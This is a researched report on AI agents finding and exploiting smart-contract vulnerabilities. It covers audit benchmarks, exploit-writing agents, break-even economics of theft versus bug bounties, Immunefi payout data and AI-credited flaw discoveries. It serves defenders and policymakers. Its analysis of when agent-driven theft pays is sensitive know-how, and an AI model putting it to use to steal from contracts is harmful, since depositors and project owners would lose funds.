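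Across all eight audits, the agents together found 6 of the 8 critical flaws, 11 of the 14 high-severity ones and 15 of the 39 medium-severity ones. Those they missed were often in a project's business logic or accounting, where a reviewer has to understand what the contract is supposed to do. The agents also found 16 serious flaws that the auditors had missed, two of high severity and 14 of medium severity.

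Auditors lose time checking false alarms, which EVMbench does not penalise. In Dedaub's test, an average of 4.5 of each agent's ten most severe findings per audit matched the human report, and about one more was a real, serious flaw that the auditors had missed. The agents rated the rest as minor, and the list is manageable for a person to check.

Dedaub ran each agent only once, and each flaw found or missed changes the overall percentages by more than 1.5 points. The firm also sells audits, so it benefits from the conclusion that AI alone is not enough. The doubling since June is still striking, and Dedaub had no commercial reason to exaggerate it. The best purpose-built agent found 60% of the serious flaws in the Solidity audits, compared with 45% for a plain model. Better results can be expensive, though. Dedaub's most elaborate system used about $756 of computing per 10,000 lines of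 code, while a single prompt to a leading model used $13 to $22.

Mansouri distinguishes audits from bug bounties. An auditor has to find as many flaws as possible in one project, while a bounty hunter needs only one serious flaw in any project, and agents are already good at finding one. Agents are therefore useful to anyone who can choose their targets, whether they mean to report a flaw or use it to steal.

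### Exploits as evidence for defenders

Defenders need working exploits too. A proof of concept lets developers confirm a reported flaw by running the attack on a private copy, instead of working out from a written description whether the flaw is real. After the repair, they can run it again to check that it fails. Auditors often lack the time to write these proofs.

*PoCo* (Andersson, Bobadilla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works from an auditor's plain-language description of a flaw. It reads the code, writes a test that demonstrates the flaw, runs the test and corrects its mistakes. In October 2025 the researchers tried it on 23 flaws from past audits with each of three models, and 50 of the 69 attempts produced a test that ran and passed. To check whether these tests demonstrated the right flaw, the researchers ran them on the code as repaired by its developers, where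 a correct test should fail. By this check 32 were correct. Another six could not run on the repaired code because the repair had changed the functions they called, and the researchers judged them correct by hand. When the researchers simply prompted the same models, without letting them run the code, they got only three correct tests.

A more detailed description from the auditor made a large difference. On nine of the flaws, the agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one correct proof from summaries of about 30 words, and five from descriptions of about 460 words that included the steps of the attack. With the longer descriptions, the tool mostly saves an auditor the work of coding an attack they already understand.

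A working exploit can also help to sort real flaws from false alarms, which are common. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 4,364 contracts reported as vulnerable, of which roughly 75% were not exploitable. The paper's own system, KASS, uses three agents to plan, write and test an attack. It produced working exploits for 98 of 104 practice contracts, most of them short, and for 9 of 11 contracts from the CVE database. It also estimates the damage an attack would do, which can help a team decide what to repair first. In one example, a standard checking tool had warned of a flaw, but KASS's planning agent recognised that a limit built into the network makes the attack impractical. This shows how KASS could filter out false alarms, but the researchers did not measure how often its judgements are right.

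The filter is reliable only if a successful test means that the flaw is real and a failed one means that it probably isn't. In both of KASS's failures on the CVE contracts, the system wrote a test that passed without running the flawed code, so the researchers had to inspect the results by hand. Failed tests can also mislead. On one practice contract, the planning agent identified a real flaw that could only be used after a short wait, but it planned to do everything at once, and the attack failed. A team that treated this failure as proof of a false alarm would have left the flaw in place.

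## What theft pays and what reporting pays

An agent costs the same to run whether its user wants to steal from a contract or report the flaw. But a thief keeps what the exploit takes, while a reporter receives a bounty, commonly 10% of the money at risk. In a model by Gervais and Zhou, who built the exploit-writing agent A1, a thief searching for flaws breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000, and a reporter only when it is worth $60,000.

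### How the break-even sums work

Most contracts have no flaw worth exploiting, so most of the cost of finding one goes to scans that find nothing. If one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable and a scan costs $3, a searcher spends about $3,000 for each vulnerable contract it scans. Gervais and Zhou also assume that a thief and a reporter scan every new contract with the same tool and have an even chance of finding a flaw first, so each spends $6,000 for each flaw it finds first. A thief breaks even on a flaw worth $6,000, but a reporter paid a 10% bounty needs one worth $60,000.

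Let c be the cost of a scan, ρ the share of contracts that are vulnerable, V the value of a flaw and b the bounty as a share of that value. The average profit per scan is ρV/2 − c for the thief and ρbV/2 − c for the reporter, so the thief breaks even at V = 2c/ρ and the reporter at V = 2c/(bρ). The reporter's break-even value is always 1/b times the thief's, so with a 10% bounty it is ten times as high, whatever the cost of a scan or the share of vulnerable contracts.

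The model assumes that a scan never misses a flaw. If we instead ignore the rival and use A1's own results, o3-pro's average cost of $3.59 a run and A1's 63% success rate give break-even values of about $5,700 and $57,000. These are close to the model's values only by coincidence, and 63% is too high for a single run because it combines the successes of six models. Using o3-pro's own rate of 54% raises the lower value to $6,600. If a rival with the same success rate is also searching, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding a flaw first is about 40%, and the break-even values rise to about $9,100 and $91,000.

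Gervais and Zhou add that thieves can spend more on further scans. A $100,000 theft pays for 33,000 scans, while the $10,000 bounty on the same flaw pays for 3,300. This advantage matters only if there are enough contracts worth scanning. Xiao and colleagues filtered half a year's new contracts on one chain and kept fewer than 3,000 candidates, so the bounty would have paid to scan them all.

### What a week's delay costs

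A searcher can profit from a flaw only until someone else exploits or fixes it. For 19 past thefts, Gervais and Zhou replayed the exploit on earlier states of the chain to find when each flaw first appeared. About half of the flaws had been open for more than 24 days before the theft, and most of the others for at least an hour. The researchers then paired these periods at random with A1's running times, 100,000 times for each model, to estimate how often A1 would have produced an exploit before the theft.

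If o3-pro started as soon as the flaw appeared, it succeeded 46.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% after a day's delay and 21.0% after a week's. The other five models' success rates also fell by more than half after a week's delay. The paper's abstract gives a much steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but it compares two different measures. The higher figures are the chance that a run finishes in time, whether or not it succeeds, while the lower ones also require a working exploit.

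The thefts date from 2021 to 2025, when few thieves can have had agents as good as today's, so thieves may now exploit flaws sooner. If so, delay would be riskier for defenders.

In a separate estimate of profits, Gervais and Zhou cap the value of each exploit at $20,000 and add overheads to the cost of each scan. They write that o3-pro stays profitable with a 30-day delay when one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, and Zhou made a similar claim in The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025). But the caption of the paper's chart gives the necessary share as six in 1,000. The formula doesn't support the lower figure, because even with a one-week delay, an average scan would earn at most $4.20 (0.1% × 21% × $20,000) and cost about $6 or more.

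### A scan of 2,849 live contracts

Xiao and colleagues directly measured the cost of searching for flaws. In October 2025 they took the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain over the previous six months and used simple filters on public data to narrow them to 2,849. Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried once to exploit each contract in simulation. Both agents found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The researchers calculated costs for GPT-5, the cheaper of the two.

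| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Scanning all 2,849 contracts | $3,476 |
| Cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Average simulated revenue per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw for a thief | $109 |
| A 10% bounty on the average flaw | $185 |

The two finds amount to 0.07% of the contracts. Since the agents probably missed some flaws, Gervais and Zhou's assumption of 0.1% looks reasonable for contracts of this kind.

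A 10% bounty would have covered about a ninth of the search's cost, leaving a reporter with a loss of roughly $1,550 per flaw. The thief's profit depended on finding both flaws. The larger was worth about $2,500, so an agent that found only that one would have lost nearly $1,000. The costs also leave out the researchers' time. It seems that, in late 2025, a thief scanning small new contracts could roughly break even.

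The larger flaw would have yielded a thief nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held the most money. A 10% bounty at that time would have been worth about $1,900, slightly more than the cost of finding one flaw. But the researchers could not reach the developers of either contract, so a reporter would probably have earned nothing.

### What thieves lose and reporters gain

Thieves risk prison and have to launder what they take. Gervais and Zhou account for neither. The Register considers the risk of arrest a small adjustment, citing an estimate that the authorities enforce the law in 0.05% of cybercrimes. That is plausible for large thefts, but a prison sentence doesn't shrink in proportion to the sum stolen. For someone who would pay $5 million to stay out of prison, a 0.05% risk of it is equivalent to losing $2,500, which is more than the average flaw in the October scan was worth.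 The risk of arrest for thefts on a public ledger may also differ from the average for all cybercrime.

Laundering costs narrow the gap but don't close it. If laundering took 30% of the proceeds, for example, a thief would break even at about $8,600, and the reporter's threshold would be seven times the thief's instead of ten times. A thief would have to lose 90% to be no better off than a reporter. Some thieves do accept about that loss. In *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, the pseudonymous security researcher samczsun describes hackers who return most of the money and keep a small part, typically 10%. They may have decided that a tenth of the money with less legal risk was worth more than all of it. Such deals could encourage people to steal first and negotiate later, because a negotiated 10% has no upper limit.

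Reporters can gain a reputation as well as money. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, model reporters and thieves racing for the same flaws and count reputation as about a third of a reporter's reward. In their main example, the thief's gain, after allowing for legal risk, is about three times the reporter's total reward. They chose these numbers to match an earlier model rather than measuring them, so the threefold gap is only an illustration.

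### Caps and minimums

Few bounty programmes pay a simple 10% of the money at risk. To earn a badge from Immunefi, programmes whose rewards for critical flaws scale with the money at risk must pay at least 10%, with a minimum of $50,000 or a quarter of the maximum reward, whichever is lower. Maximum rewards vary widely. One Immunefi programme pays 10%, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $1 million. Another pays 10%, with a minimum of $10,000 and a maximum of $50,000.

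| Money at risk | Bounty with a $1 million cap | Bounty with a $50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $10 million | $1 million | $50,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | $50,000 |

In the more generous programme, reporting pays better than theft for any flaw worth less than $50,000. For a flaw that endangers $100 million, that programme pays the reporter 1% of the amount at risk, and the smaller programme pays 0.05%. Cork Protocol, a DeFi project, offered a bounty of at most $100,000, less than 1% of the roughly $12 million it then lost in May 2025, according to Rekt's *Cutting Corners*.

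A minimum bounty of $10,000 would also cover the cost of searching in Gervais and Zhou's model, where a searcher needs $6,000 from each successful theft or bounty to break even. *1,100+ Valid Critical Vulnerabilities Later*, by HackenProof, which sells bounty programmes, puts the average payment for a confirmed critical flaw at about $22,000. At that average, a reporter would break even if only one contract in about 3,700 were vulnerable. Contracts with a bounty have often been audited, so flaws in them may be rarer than that. Still, Gervais and Zhou's conclusion that reporters cannot afford to search seems wrong for programmes with a reasonable minimum. It applies mainly to contracts with no bounty.

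Large maximum rewards are a poor guide to what reporters earn. Lido's *Bug Bounty Program with Immunefi* advertises rewards of up to $2 million, but by August 2026 it had paid just over $395,000 for 43 reports, an average of about $9,200.

### Rivals, entry rules and falling prices

More rivals make searching less profitable for everyone. With ten equally good searchers instead of two, the break-even value rises to $30,000 for the thief and $300,000 for the reporter. The rate at which two people find the same flaw is uncertain. Oyama and colleagues cite RAND data on conventional software, where the rate was below 1% over 90 days and about 40% over fourteen years. The rate may be higher for smart contracts, since anyone can run the same few models on the same public code. Other people independently found both flaws from the October scan. Frequent overlap makes it risky to keep a flaw secret,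 which should push people to report or steal sooner.

Reporters also face rules that thieves can ignore. To limit poor AI-written reports, Immunefi allows newly registered researchers one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Cantina takes a deposit and keeps it if the report is spam. In the main example of Oyama and colleagues' model, increasing such burdens cuts the number of expert reporters from about 26 to 9, and thieves win more races. The software's owner spends less on bounties and on sorting reports, but when sorting is cheap, the extra theft costs more than the owner saves, and owners with the most to lose suffer most. The model leaves out the worthless reports that the rules are meant to stop, so it probably understates the rules' benefit.

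Falling prices for AI models help both thieves and the people who report vulnerabilities. According to Xiao and colleagues, the median amount of text a Claude model processed per successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations. *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026) describes a detection system that checked 359 contracts for at most $23.70, or about 7 cents each. The system doesn't write exploits, and someone still has to check its warnings, so a full search costs more.

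If the cost of a scan falls from $3 to 30 cents for everyone, thieves break even at $600 and reporters at $6,000. Thieves can then profit from much smaller contracts, a change that DL News also describes. Reporters can afford to search for flaws worth between $6,000 and $60,000, which previously paid only thieves, while flaws worth between $600 and $6,000 pay only thieves. zkSecurity points out that cheap attempts also weaken the protection that projects built on advanced cryptography had because few attackers could understand them.

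### Owners can afford to scan

Zhou himself gave the main reply to the argument he made with Gervais. He told The Register that project teams should continuously run tools like A1 on their own contracts, because a team could lose all the deposits and an attacker could take them all, while a white hat's reward is often capped at 10%.

The owner's position is even better than this suggests, because an owner doesn't have to search thousands of other people's contracts. On Mansouri's figures, a plain model costs at most $22 per 10,000 lines of code and finds about 45% of the serious flaws. If there is a 0.1% chance that the code has a flaw a thief would use, a $22 scan is worth its price once the code holds about $49,000. New, unaudited code probably has a higher chance of a serious flaw, so the threshold may be lower. An owner can also scan before deployment, when nobody is competing to exploit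 the flaw and fixing it takes only an ordinary edit.

One weakness of this reply is that an owner has to find every flaw. Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, made this point in May 2026 when he advised investors to leave DeFi, according to CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?*. A thief with the same agent will tend to miss many of the flaws the owner missed, so one good scan removes much of the thief's advantage. But the thief can try again or wait for a better model, so owners have to repeat their scans whenever a stronger model appears.

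Another weakness is that the deposits belong to users. samczsun notes that a project can spend its own treasury on security but has no right to spend users' deposits. Its security budget may therefore not grow with the money at risk. An owner who would lose only a tenth of the deposits has the same incentive as a reporter with a 10% bounty, and would find the $22 scan worthwhile only if deposits exceeded about $490,000. Large projects hold far more than that, so the cost of a scan does not justify skipping it.

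The reply fails completely for contracts whose owners have left or cannot be found. These contracts keep running and may still hold money, but no owner is available to scan them, repair them or pay a bounty. The bounty share b in the formula is then zero, so no flaw is valuable enough to cover the cost of a reporter's search, and only thieves and volunteers have a reason to look.

### Larger bounties

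Gervais and Zhou suggest raising bounties close to the full amount a thief could take through the flaw, or making defensive scans ten times cheaper than offensive ones. A bounty for the full amount would cost the owner as much as the theft, so smaller increases are more realistic. The best evidence on smaller increases comes from outside crypto.

In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems, from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares reports before and after the change. The number of confirmed flaws rose by about 37%, or 13 a month. Reports of exceptional quality tripled, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and the average payment for them rose by 157%. There was no significant change in Google programmes that had not raised their rewards. The number of new participants stayed about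 the same, but some newcomers were unusually productive, and experienced researchers moved to more valuable targets.

The response was weaker for the broader group of flaws rated high or critical, whose number rose by 55% while the average payment rose by 230%. Oyama and colleagues cite an older study of more than 3,800 programme-months on the platform HackerOne, which found that researchers responded little to higher bounties. Large rewards seem to attract a few very skilled people without increasing the overall supply much. Neither study covers smart contracts or the period of capable AI agents, and neither can show whether higher rewards persuade would-be thieves to report.

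samczsun opposes larger bounties for established projects. Few people can find flaws in code that many others have already checked, and the chance of success is so small that no practical reward would make the search worthwhile. Bounties that grow with deposits also give a researcher a reason to keep a flaw secret until the contract holds more. For this reason the two Immunefi programmes in the table set minimum rewards, and they calculate the money at risk when the researcher submits the report. AI agents weaken both of samczsun's objections, since they make searching cheaper and make it more likely that someone else will find the flaw first.

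samczsun would rather spend the money on a new audit every year. An audit changes the payoff because a firm on a fixed fee earns its money whether or not it finds anything. Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, distinguish such firms from auditors who earn money only for the flaws they find. A fixed fee suits code in which flaws are rare, but it gives the auditor less reason to keep looking. Immunefi's *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported* argues for bounties instead, on the grounds that four firms audited Balancer eleven times before it lost $128 million. Balancer also had a bounty programme, so the theft is evidence against relying on either one.

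### Funded scanning and insurance

A foundation that pays for scans can count all the money it saves as a benefit, so its break-even value is close to a thief's. By that measure the October scan would barely have been worthwhile, since it cost $3,476 and the flaws put $3,694 at risk. But the sums are small, and the $1 million that the Ethereum Foundation set aside for audit subsidies in April 2026 would pay for nearly 290 such scans. The subsidies instead cover up to 30% of the cost of a professional audit, according to *Ethereum Foundation Launches $1M Audit Fund to Boost Blockchain Security* (Oramas, 2026). They go to teams that are about to launch, so they don't help contracts without a team.

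Solana Foundation (2026) announced that it would pay for security evaluations of DeFi projects on Solana, another blockchain. According to The Defiant's *Solana Foundation Launches STRIDE Security Program*, it also pays for continuous monitoring of projects that hold more than $10 million, and for formal verification (mathematical proof that code meets its specification) of those that hold more than $100 million. These thresholds direct the money to projects with the most to lose, which can also best afford to pay for their own security. Small contracts, where cheap scanning has most changed a thief's prospects, get less.

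Anthropic now offers free security scans to maintainers of open-source software (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). A similar offer for smart contracts would let any team that accepted it search its code for vulnerabilities for free. For abandoned contracts, a funder would also need someone with the ability and the legal right to move the money to safety.

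Insurance could give someone other than the owner a reason to scan. An insurer that has to repay depositors after a theft would save money by finding the flaw first, and it could charge less for contracts that pass regular scans. Armor's *Immunefi Bug Bounty* describes a service through which users could insure their deposits in various DeFi projects, with Nexus as the underwriter. This shows that a market for such insurance has existed, but not that insurers scan the contracts they cover or that insured contracts suffer fewer thefts. Insurance could also make depositors less careful about where they put their money.

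## Vulnerabilities reported for payment

On Immunefi, nearly twice as many researchers found a confirmed critical vulnerability in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. AI's share of the increase is harder to establish, because researchers rarely have to disclose how they found a flaw.

### From a finding to a payment

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a lending contract whose owner runs a bounty programme. The researcher submits a report through the bounty platform, explaining the flaw and the damage it could do, with a proof of concept attached. Staff or software then triage the report, classing it as valid, duplicate or worthless. They check whether the programme covers the contract, whether anyone has already reported the flaw and whether the proof of concept works. The project's engineers confirm the flaw, repair the code and settle on a severity rating, which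 largely determines the reward.

If a researcher and a project disagree, the platform can mediate. Projects may also want to know whom they are paying. For a competition on the Plume Network blockchain's code, the rules in Immunefi's *Attackathon* required researchers to provide their name, date of birth, proof of address and a copy of their passport. A researcher who didn't supply these within 14 days of a request could lose the reward. The rules also let researchers publish a report once the project had fixed the flaw and paid, or had closed the report as invalid.

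AI can now do part of the work at every step before payment. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation's protocol security team uses many agents at once to search for flaws. Some agents propose specific ways a piece of code might fail, and others each try to build a test that demonstrates one of these failures. Further agents study what the team has accepted and rejected, propose new hypotheses, check each candidate independently and remove duplicates. The agents coordinate through shared files, without a central program assigning work, and a person decides which findings are real. A freelance bounty hunter can organise agents in the same way.

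The Ethereum Foundation also publishes instructions for AI agents that help people submit reports to its bounty programme. For most targets, a report must demonstrate the flaw on a small test network or in a reproducible test of the blockchain's state. A unit test, which runs one piece of code in isolation, is not enough, and neither is a proof that starts from conditions that could never arise. The instructions include a checklist for agents that review submissions, so the foundation evidently expects agents to help both write and review reports.

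Some platforms use software to screen reports before a person reads them. Immunefi's triage agent reviews every report in its audit competitions and forwards the ones that need human review. HackenProof says its system sorts about 70% of submissions without a human. HackenProof's *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage* describes a connection that lets a project's own AI model read the queue of reports, including reviewers' past comments and decisions.

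### More successful researchers, but hardly more projects

Immunefi's figures for critical vulnerabilities are the clearest sign of growth:

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with a confirmed critical vulnerability | 107 | 207 |
| Money paid for critical vulnerabilities | $6.1 million | $13.7 million |
| Programmes affected | 79 | 85 |
| Critical vulnerabilities in November alone | 6 | 37 |

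Payments per successful researcher rose only from about $57,000 to $66,000, so most of the increase in total payments went to additional researchers. The November figures suggest that the growth had not slowed by the end of the period, though a single month can be unusual.

Spending on rewards doubled, but the number of affected programmes rose by only 8%. There were about 1.4 successful researchers per affected programme in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026. Researchers may concentrate on programmes with large rewards and code that changes often. Of the 364 programmes in Immunefi's data that had received a critical report by February 2026, 129 had received them in at least two years, and one had received 50. Another possible explanation is that most other programmes have no critical flaw that current agents can find.

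Immunefi also reports that about half of its active programmes receive a critical report in any calendar year, and that this share has barely changed in five years. A stable share would help explain the flat count, but Immunefi must be using "active" narrowly. If 79 programmes were half of the active ones, only about 160 would be active, whereas Immunefi protects more than 650 projects.

### Why Immunefi's totals disagree

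In the first half of 2026, Immunefi paid researchers about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). That is almost as much as the $13.7 million in the table, which covers nearly twice as many months but only critical bugs. The half-year total includes valid bugs of every severity.

The two totals give a rough estimate of the share paid for critical vulnerabilities. Immunefi paid out $2.32 million in July, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). If it kept paying at that rate until November, it paid about $25 million over the eleven months, a little over half of it for critical vulnerabilities. Over the platform's history the share is about four fifths, or $107.3 million of roughly $130 million by February 2026. The share may be lower in 2026 because less severe reports grew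 faster than critical ones, or because there were fewer very large rewards. One $10 million reward makes up 9% of the $107.3 million.

In its monthly updates, Immunefi also counted 339 "threats prevented" in May, 317 in June and 374 in July. The 18% rise from June to July matches the growth Immunefi announced for confirmed and paid bounty reports, so the two counts are almost certainly the same. If so, May and June supplied 656 of the half-year's 837 valid bugs, and the first four months only 181. Reports may have surged in the spring, or the 837 may exclude duplicates that the monthly counts include.

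The figure for 2025 is also uncertain, and matters more because it is the baseline for the claim of growth. The abstract of a conference talk, Security Alliance's *Inside Immunefi’s Highest-Paying Bug Bounties of 2025* (2026), puts Immunefi's payments for critical vulnerabilities that year at close to $11 million. Both figures can be right only if Immunefi paid nearly $5 million in December 2025. That is possible, since the talk mentions seven-figure rewards, but one figure might also use the date of the report and the other the date of payment. Payments in 2026 through the end of November were only about a quarter higher than $11 million. The number of successful researchers is better evidence of growth, because one very large reward cannot distort it.

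Immunefi's own studies differ on the share of reports that are critical. In one, the share is about 20%, counting only reports that Immunefi both confirmed and paid. In the other, it is 14.9%, calculated by dividing 1,143 critical flaws in blockchain and smart contract code by all 7,695 confirmed bounty reports, which may include reports on websites and other software.

Immunefi sells services and has its own crypto token, so it has more than one reason to publicise growth. Its comparison with competitors deserves the most caution. Immunefi calculates its 92% share of critical disclosures by crediting HackenProof with at most 79, an estimate based on the rewards of 16 programmes. HackenProof claims more than 1,100. Some of those probably concern websites or other software, which Immunefi doesn't count. If all of them were comparable, Immunefi's share would fall to about 51%.

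The same study counts roughly 1,238 critical vulnerabilities that researchers reported and 320 that attackers exploited, a ratio of nearly four to one. HackenProof's own figure would make the ratio about seven to one. Neither ratio measures how often people who find a flaw choose to report it, because the reports come only from projects with a bounty, while the thefts come from all projects. The data also end in early 2026, before most of the growth in AI-assisted reporting.

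### How much of the growth is due to AI

Immunefi cannot track its researchers' use of AI but believes nearly all of them use it. The best measurement comes from website software. Wordfence, which protects WordPress sites, asks everyone who reports a flaw to its bounty programme whether AI helped. According to its paper *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share who said yes rose from 16% in the first week of full tracking to about 66% by the spring. Wordfence pays the same reward either way, which removes the main reason to lie.

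If two thirds of the people who look for flaws in website plugins use AI, a similar or larger share of smart contract researchers plausibly do too. But Wordfence counts any use of AI, from an agent finding the flaw unaided to a chatbot tidying up the description. The share of AI-assisted reports therefore doesn't show how many flaws people would have missed without AI.

The timing of the growth also suggests that AI contributed. HackerOne, a bounty platform for all kinds of software, describes January 2026 as its last month of human-only submissions and says the AI-driven surge began in February, when more advanced models and tools came out (Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*). The change was probably more gradual, because Wordfence's submissions began to climb in October 2025. Immunefi also grew from about 60,000 registered researchers at the time of its market study to more than 92,000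 by the middle of 2026. Some of the extra critical reports may come from this larger membership, though cheap AI help may be why many of the newcomers joined.

### Flaws that projects credit to AI

An affected project's statement that an AI tool found a flaw is better evidence than an announcement by the tool's seller. One of the clearest examples came from the XRP Ledger, a blockchain, in early 2026.

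The XRP Ledger's developers had written a feature called Batch, which groups several transactions together, and network operators were voting on whether to activate it. On 19 February the researcher Pranamya Keshkamat and Apex, an autonomous tool made by Cantina AI, reported a flaw in how the feature checked signatures, which could have let an attacker spend other people's money. XRPL Labs' *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (2026) credits Apex with identifying the flaw and thanks Keshkamat and Cantina AI for a detailed report with a proof of concept. Engineers confirmed the flaw with their own test the same day and advised the operators to vote against the feature. An emergency release on 23 February prevented its activation, and the public report followed two days later. No funds were at risk, because the feature had never been live.

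In April 2026 Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports the development of the privacy-focused cryptocurrency Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to search for flaws. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and the next day Hornby used it to find an error that would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins without detection. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) write in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the model helped write a complete exploit, which Hornby ran only on a private test network. Developers had repaired the live network by 2 June. The error had been there since May 2022, and because Zcash hides transaction details, nobody can prove that it was never used.

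Hornby played a large part in the discovery. He knew the protocol well, had built his own tools around the model and had it examine one small part of the code. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the error earlier, partly because so few people had the skill to find it. That reason applies less to future exploits, since other people can now use the same model.

The Ethereum Foundation's AI agents found a flaw that could crash software in the network that Ethereum computers use to exchange messages. The flaw has been fixed, and its entry in the CVE database credits the foundation's team. Octane Security, an outside firm, reported that its AI tool had found a serious flaw in Nethermind, a program that many computers use to take part in Ethereum. According to DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers ‘high-severity’ bug in Ethereum software*, the flaw could have affected nearly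 40% of the network's validators, the computers that approve new blocks. The foundation confirmed its severity and paid Octane $50,000, which was the maximum reward according to ForkLog. The payment shows that the flaw was real, but the account of how the tool found it comes from Octane.

Only the Nethermind flaw is known to have earned a bounty. Hornby had a contract to search for flaws, and XRPL Labs thanked its reporters without mentioning a reward. All four flaws were in the software that blockchains run on, not in smart contracts. The maintainers of that software publish detailed reports and can issue repairs. Many of the critical flaws that Immunefi pays for are in smart contracts, and AI must have helped find some of them, but there is no comparable public credit for those finds.

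### Audit competitions

In an audit competition, many researchers and AI agents look for flaws in the same code. According to Immunefi's *Audit Competitions*, the project usually chooses the code, the prize pool, the dates and the standard of proof. For one to four weeks, anyone registered with Immunefi can submit reports, paying a fee for each, and the project can fix flaws as they are reported. Immunefi then decides how severe each flaw is, identifies duplicates, hears disputes and pays out the pool. Immunefi says dozens of autonomous AI systems now compete alongside human researchers.

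A recent competition for Base, with a prize pool of $250,000, attracted more than 2,500 reports, so the average report earned less than $100 even if the whole pool went to researchers. Another, for the project Plether, had an $80,000 pool and attracted 310 researchers, who found 18 critical vulnerabilities. In mid-November Immunefi was still evaluating the results. If the entire pool went to the critical findings, researchers would earn an average of about $4,400 for each, well below the median of $20,000 for a critical flaw in Immunefi's ongoing bounty programmes.

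Detailed results are available for a competition on the code of ENS, a service that gives Ethereum addresses readable names. The competition ended in October and had a pool of $70,000. Immunefi's ranking lists 186 researchers and about 480 valid reports, but only about 75 were the main report of a flaw. The rest were duplicates, which earn little. One participant submitted 23 valid reports, 17 of them critical, but earned only $1,410 because 22 were duplicates. More than half of the participants earned $35 or less, and 53 earned nothing.

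Gervais and Zhou's model of searching leaves open how often rivals find the same flaw. A duplicate rate of about 85% means they do so very often on public code with a deadline and a prize. The rate should be lower for a live contract that few people are watching, but a researcher who expects to be the only person with a good agent is probably mistaken.

Immunefi argues that competitions find more than conventional audits. It compared 58 of its competitions with 1,178 published reports from three leading audit firms:

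| Measure | Competitions | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of critical or high-severity findings | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Median number of such findings | 2 | 0 |
| Share with at least one critical finding | More than 1 in 2 | 1 in 6 |
| Estimated cost per critical or high-severity finding | $6,548 | About $66,000 |

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups reviewed different code. The audits may include many short reviews of small changes, and Immunefi rates the severity of findings in its own competitions. The audit cost is based on an assumed price of $100,000 per report, and the competition cost leaves out Immunefi's fee.

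The $6,548 figure is also hard to reconcile with the size of the prize pools. At that price, the 361 serious findings would have cost about $2.4 million in rewards, but the finished competitions on Immunefi's list offered about $5.6 million, not counting Immunefi's larger events. Immunefi notes that a third of competitions paid out less than their maximum, which may explain part of the gap. If the listed competitions had paid out all $5.6 million, each finding would have cost about $15,000, still much less than Immunefi's estimate for audits.

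A competition on the code of the blockchain Flare avoids some of these problems, because auditors had reviewed the same code repeatedly since 2022. A review of one part a month before the competition found no high-severity flaws. In the competition, 151 researchers submitted 633 reports and found nine distinct high-severity flaws that could have cost users money. Immunefi picked the example to sell its product, but it is good evidence that a clean audit can miss several serious flaws.

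### How long an audit stays useful

An audit shows that certain people, using the tools of their day, found no further flaws in a particular version of the code. It loses value when developers change the code, and it can also lose value when tools for finding flaws improve, even if the code stays the same. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* makes the second point most strongly. The firm considers most three-year-old audits almost worthless, even for unchanged code, and expects audits of live projects to need renewal every so many months. zkSecurity sells audits and an AI auditor, so it would profit from those renewals.

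The Zcash error is the best single piece of evidence for zkSecurity's view. Skilled cryptographers had examined the faulty code for years, and an expert using a new model found the error a day after the model's release. Mansouri's tests at Dedaub also support this view, because the detection rate roughly doubled within a few months. An audit from before that improvement is now less reassuring, because a thief can search the code with better tools than the auditors had.

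The XRP Ledger case is more ambiguous. Halborn, a security firm, assigned one full-time engineer to review the Batch feature in January and February 2025. The review found two critical flaws, which the developers fixed. A year later, Apex found another critical flaw. Either Halborn's engineer missed it or the developers introduced it afterwards. A second review of the same code was worth paying for in the first case, while the developers needed a review of each change in the second. XRPL Labs now plans to make AI-assisted audits a standard step in its review process, which would help in either case.

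There is also evidence that good audits stay useful. When Baxevanis's team ran its agents on mature code that many people had already audited, almost none of the candidate flaws were real. Code that fewer people had explored yielded more real flaws. Several independent reviews of a stable contract will probably stay useful for longer than one review of a contract that has changed every month since.

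An agent scan is cheap enough for most teams to repeat with each new model, as the comparison of owners' and thieves' costs showed. A full human audit is too expensive to repeat that often and makes most sense after a major change. A scan that finds nothing is limited evidence that a contract is safe, because single agents tend to miss flaws that appear only after a particular sequence of valid steps. According to Baxevanis, agents are more useful for finding these flaws if they suggest sequences for conventional testing software to try.

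### Sorting reports written with AI

Baxevanis found that most of his team's candidate vulnerabilities were wrong, duplicates or out of scope. Some proofs of concept succeed only in a version of the program that nobody uses, and others depend on internal values that no real attacker could produce. Agents write invalid proofs as quickly and confidently as valid ones, so the work has shifted from finding flaws to checking them. When outsiders submit their agents' output unchecked, the project has to do the checking.

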